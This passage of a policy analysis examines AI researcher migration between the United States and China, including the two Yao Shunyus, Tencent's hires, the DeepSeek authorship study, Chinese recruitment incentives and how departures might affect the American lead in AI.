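Two of the best-known job moves of 2025 involved men with the same name in English. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) warns readers not to confuse them. Both studied at Tsinghua, and each left a San Francisco AI company in September 2025, but only one went to China.

| | Yao Shunyu, agent researcher | Yao Shunyu, physicist |
|---|---|---|
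| Doctorate | Princeton | Stanford |
| Left | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Joined | Tencent, in China | Google DeepMind |

The first Yao, born in 1998, joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on AI agents. On 17 December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, made him its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of two new departments, for large language models and AI infrastructure (Caixin Global, 2026). In January he told a conference that it felt great to be back in China (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*). He gave no sign there of having felt pushed out.

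The second Yao spent a year at Anthropic, where he worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Metz and Tan report that he left partly because executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," he wrote on his blog, adding that he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree too. He said this was about 40% of his reason for leaving.

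Anthropic therefore lost a researcher partly over its public statements about China, and he stayed in the United States because Google hired him. If every leading lab had taken the same position, he might have found it harder to stay. His case is stronger evidence than Yang's that public statements can drive researchers away, because he gave the reason himself. But he is one person, and he left mostly for other reasons.

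Tencent soon hired Yonglong Tian, another of Yao's former colleagues at OpenAI. Tian, who had also worked at Google, joined in July 2026, leads the company's work on models that handle images as well as text, and reports to Yao, according to TechNode (2026). The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencents LLM team* notes that both men are Tsinghua graduates. One senior returnee can make it easier to recruit the next, so departures may cluster in ways that an average departure rate of 2.3% a year would not predict.

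Researchers also bring knowledge from China to America. Kaiming He earned his doctorate in Hong Kong and then worked at Microsoft's lab in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), citing *Nature*, reports that the ResNet paper is the most cited of the century. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, which could not have hired him if they had ruled out researchers who had worked in Beijing.

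Lists of names are a poor way to judge whether the United States is gaining or losing researchers overall. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant-identification app, but it covers all of science, and nobody publishes a matching list of people who stayed. The seven Chinese-born researchers whom Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 also made headlines, but they came from OpenAI and Google, so the country gained no researchers.

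None of these moves is evidence of a crime, and no prosecutor or former employer is publicly known to have accused Yao, Tian or Yang of taking trade secrets. Linwei Ding's offence was copying confidential files, and he would have been just as guilty if he had stayed in California. Treating every return as a suspected theft would give people thinking of going home a reason to leave quickly and tell their employer nothing.

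### What returnees bring with them

The legal distinction between skill and secrets matters less to a strategist who wants to keep China behind. A researcher who has spent a year building agents at OpenAI knows which approaches failed, and Tencent can benefit from her judgement even if she never reveals a specific method. On this view, American labs are training their future competitors, and each returnee does what Ding did, but lawfully. This is the best argument against openness in this part of the debate because it doesn't depend on anyone being a spy.

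In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, examined how much DeepSeek had relied on American training. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had caused American technology shares to fall that January. Zegart and Johnston were able to trace the careers of 201 people credited on five DeepSeek papers. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only in China. Another 49, about a quarter, had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

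Zegart and Johnston treated both results as bad news for the United States because China could produce a leading AI team without American universities, and where those universities had helped, the knowledge had mostly flowed to China. The second point needs some caution because the study counts a student who visited for a year the same as one who spent six years on a doctorate. It also does not show which of DeepSeek's ideas came from whom, so the few returnees' influence on their colleagues is unknown.

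The study weakens the case for keeping Chinese students out. If the United States had refused entry to all 49, DeepSeek would still have had more than three-quarters of its authors. Such a policy would also have kept out people who stayed in the United States. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, almost nine stayed for every one who went to China. But DeepSeek is known for hiring young graduates of Chinese universities, so returnees may matter more at companies such as Moonshot and Tencent, where they are in charge.

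Much of the exchange between American and Chinese researchers does not require anyone to move. Metz and Tan report that, according to a count by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI papers, American and Chinese researchers have worked together more often since 2018 than those of any other two countries. Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers and Meta on at least 28. CSET found that 82 of 217 leading researchers in the United States had written at least one paper with somebody in China between 2010 and 2021. American companies also benefit from work done in China. Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that many US start-ups build on them because they are cheap and good.

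### Grants, housing and passports

China is working hard to get its researchers back. Shenzhen offers qualifying founders up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and a district of Beijing offers housing, office space and capital, 凤凰网 reports. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, a successor to the Thousand Talents Program, offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan and help buying a home. Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to stop them leaving, according to Stan.

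These sums are small next to what a leading American lab pays, so money probably isn't the main attraction for someone like Yao. Tencent could offer him control of its model research at 27 or 28, which OpenAI was very unlikely to do. Guo Yichen, a founder with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard who splits his time between Singapore and Beijing, said his record counted for more with Chinese investors than it ever would in Silicon Valley.

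The large number of students returning to China is weak evidence about AI. China's education ministry reported that 570,600 students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back. These totals cover every subject and country, and a student who takes a one-year business degree in Manchester, for example, usually intends to go home.

China has had less success with foreigners. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*) reports that over two years China introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants. According to the article's summary, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. The wording is ambiguous, but the figure seems to compare Chinese researchers in America with foreigners who moved to China. It is not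 the share of Chinese researchers who return home.

The United States can recruit from the whole world, while China relies almost entirely on people who grew up there. If Washington turns away Chinese researchers, it gives up this advantage in the one group the two countries really compete for.

Beijing has also begun to make it harder for AI staff to leave China. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information or be detained there. The news site The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research employees. Neither restriction came from a published law, so it is hard to say how many people they cover.

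These reports suggest that Chinese officials also worry about insider transfer, and think their own researchers know things worth protecting. A Chinese engineer in California might hesitate to accept a job in Hangzhou, because she may not be free to change her mind. The United States could benefit from that hesitation if it stayed open to Chinese researchers. At present, though, she has a similar worry about the United States. Metz and Tan found that Chinese researchers there were afraid to travel abroad in case officials refused to let them back in.

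### From departures to a lost lead

Toner told Metz and Tan that the industry sees a wider crackdown on Chinese talent as "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI". Sheehan thinks the benefits of employing these researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Both may well be right, but the studies above measure numbers of people and papers and how people feel, and none measures the American lead.

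Those counts matter to the American lead in AI only if three things are true. First, policy has to make researchers leave or stay away who would otherwise have worked in the United States. Second, their replacements have to be worse, or the researchers have to help a competitor in ways it couldn't have managed without them. Third, the difference has to affect the quality of the models. The NIH study is the best evidence for any of these, but it concerns medical research. Kimi K3 is evidence that a returnee can build a competitive lab, but there is little reason to think he returned because of American policy. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the United States has far better access to advanced chips, so it could lose researchers for some time before its models fell behind.

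In the earlier formula for whether a ban is worthwhile, *V* was the loss from doing without a researcher and *K* was the harm done if the researcher joined a Chinese competitor. Departures so far suggest that both vary enormously between people. Half of the ten returnees in the Carnegie sample became professors, who publish papers that Americans can read. One, Yang, founded a company worth $35 billion. An average would describe none of the ten well, and no lab can tell in advance which of its young researchers will found such a company.

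A lab with 300 Chinese-origin researchers would expect to lose about seven a year at 2.3%, the annual rate in the Carnegie sample. If harsher vetting raised the rate to 4%, it would expect to lose 12. A large lab could replace the five additional people without much trouble if they were ordinary engineers. It would have a harder time if one of them led its work on agents and three members of her team followed her to Tencent.
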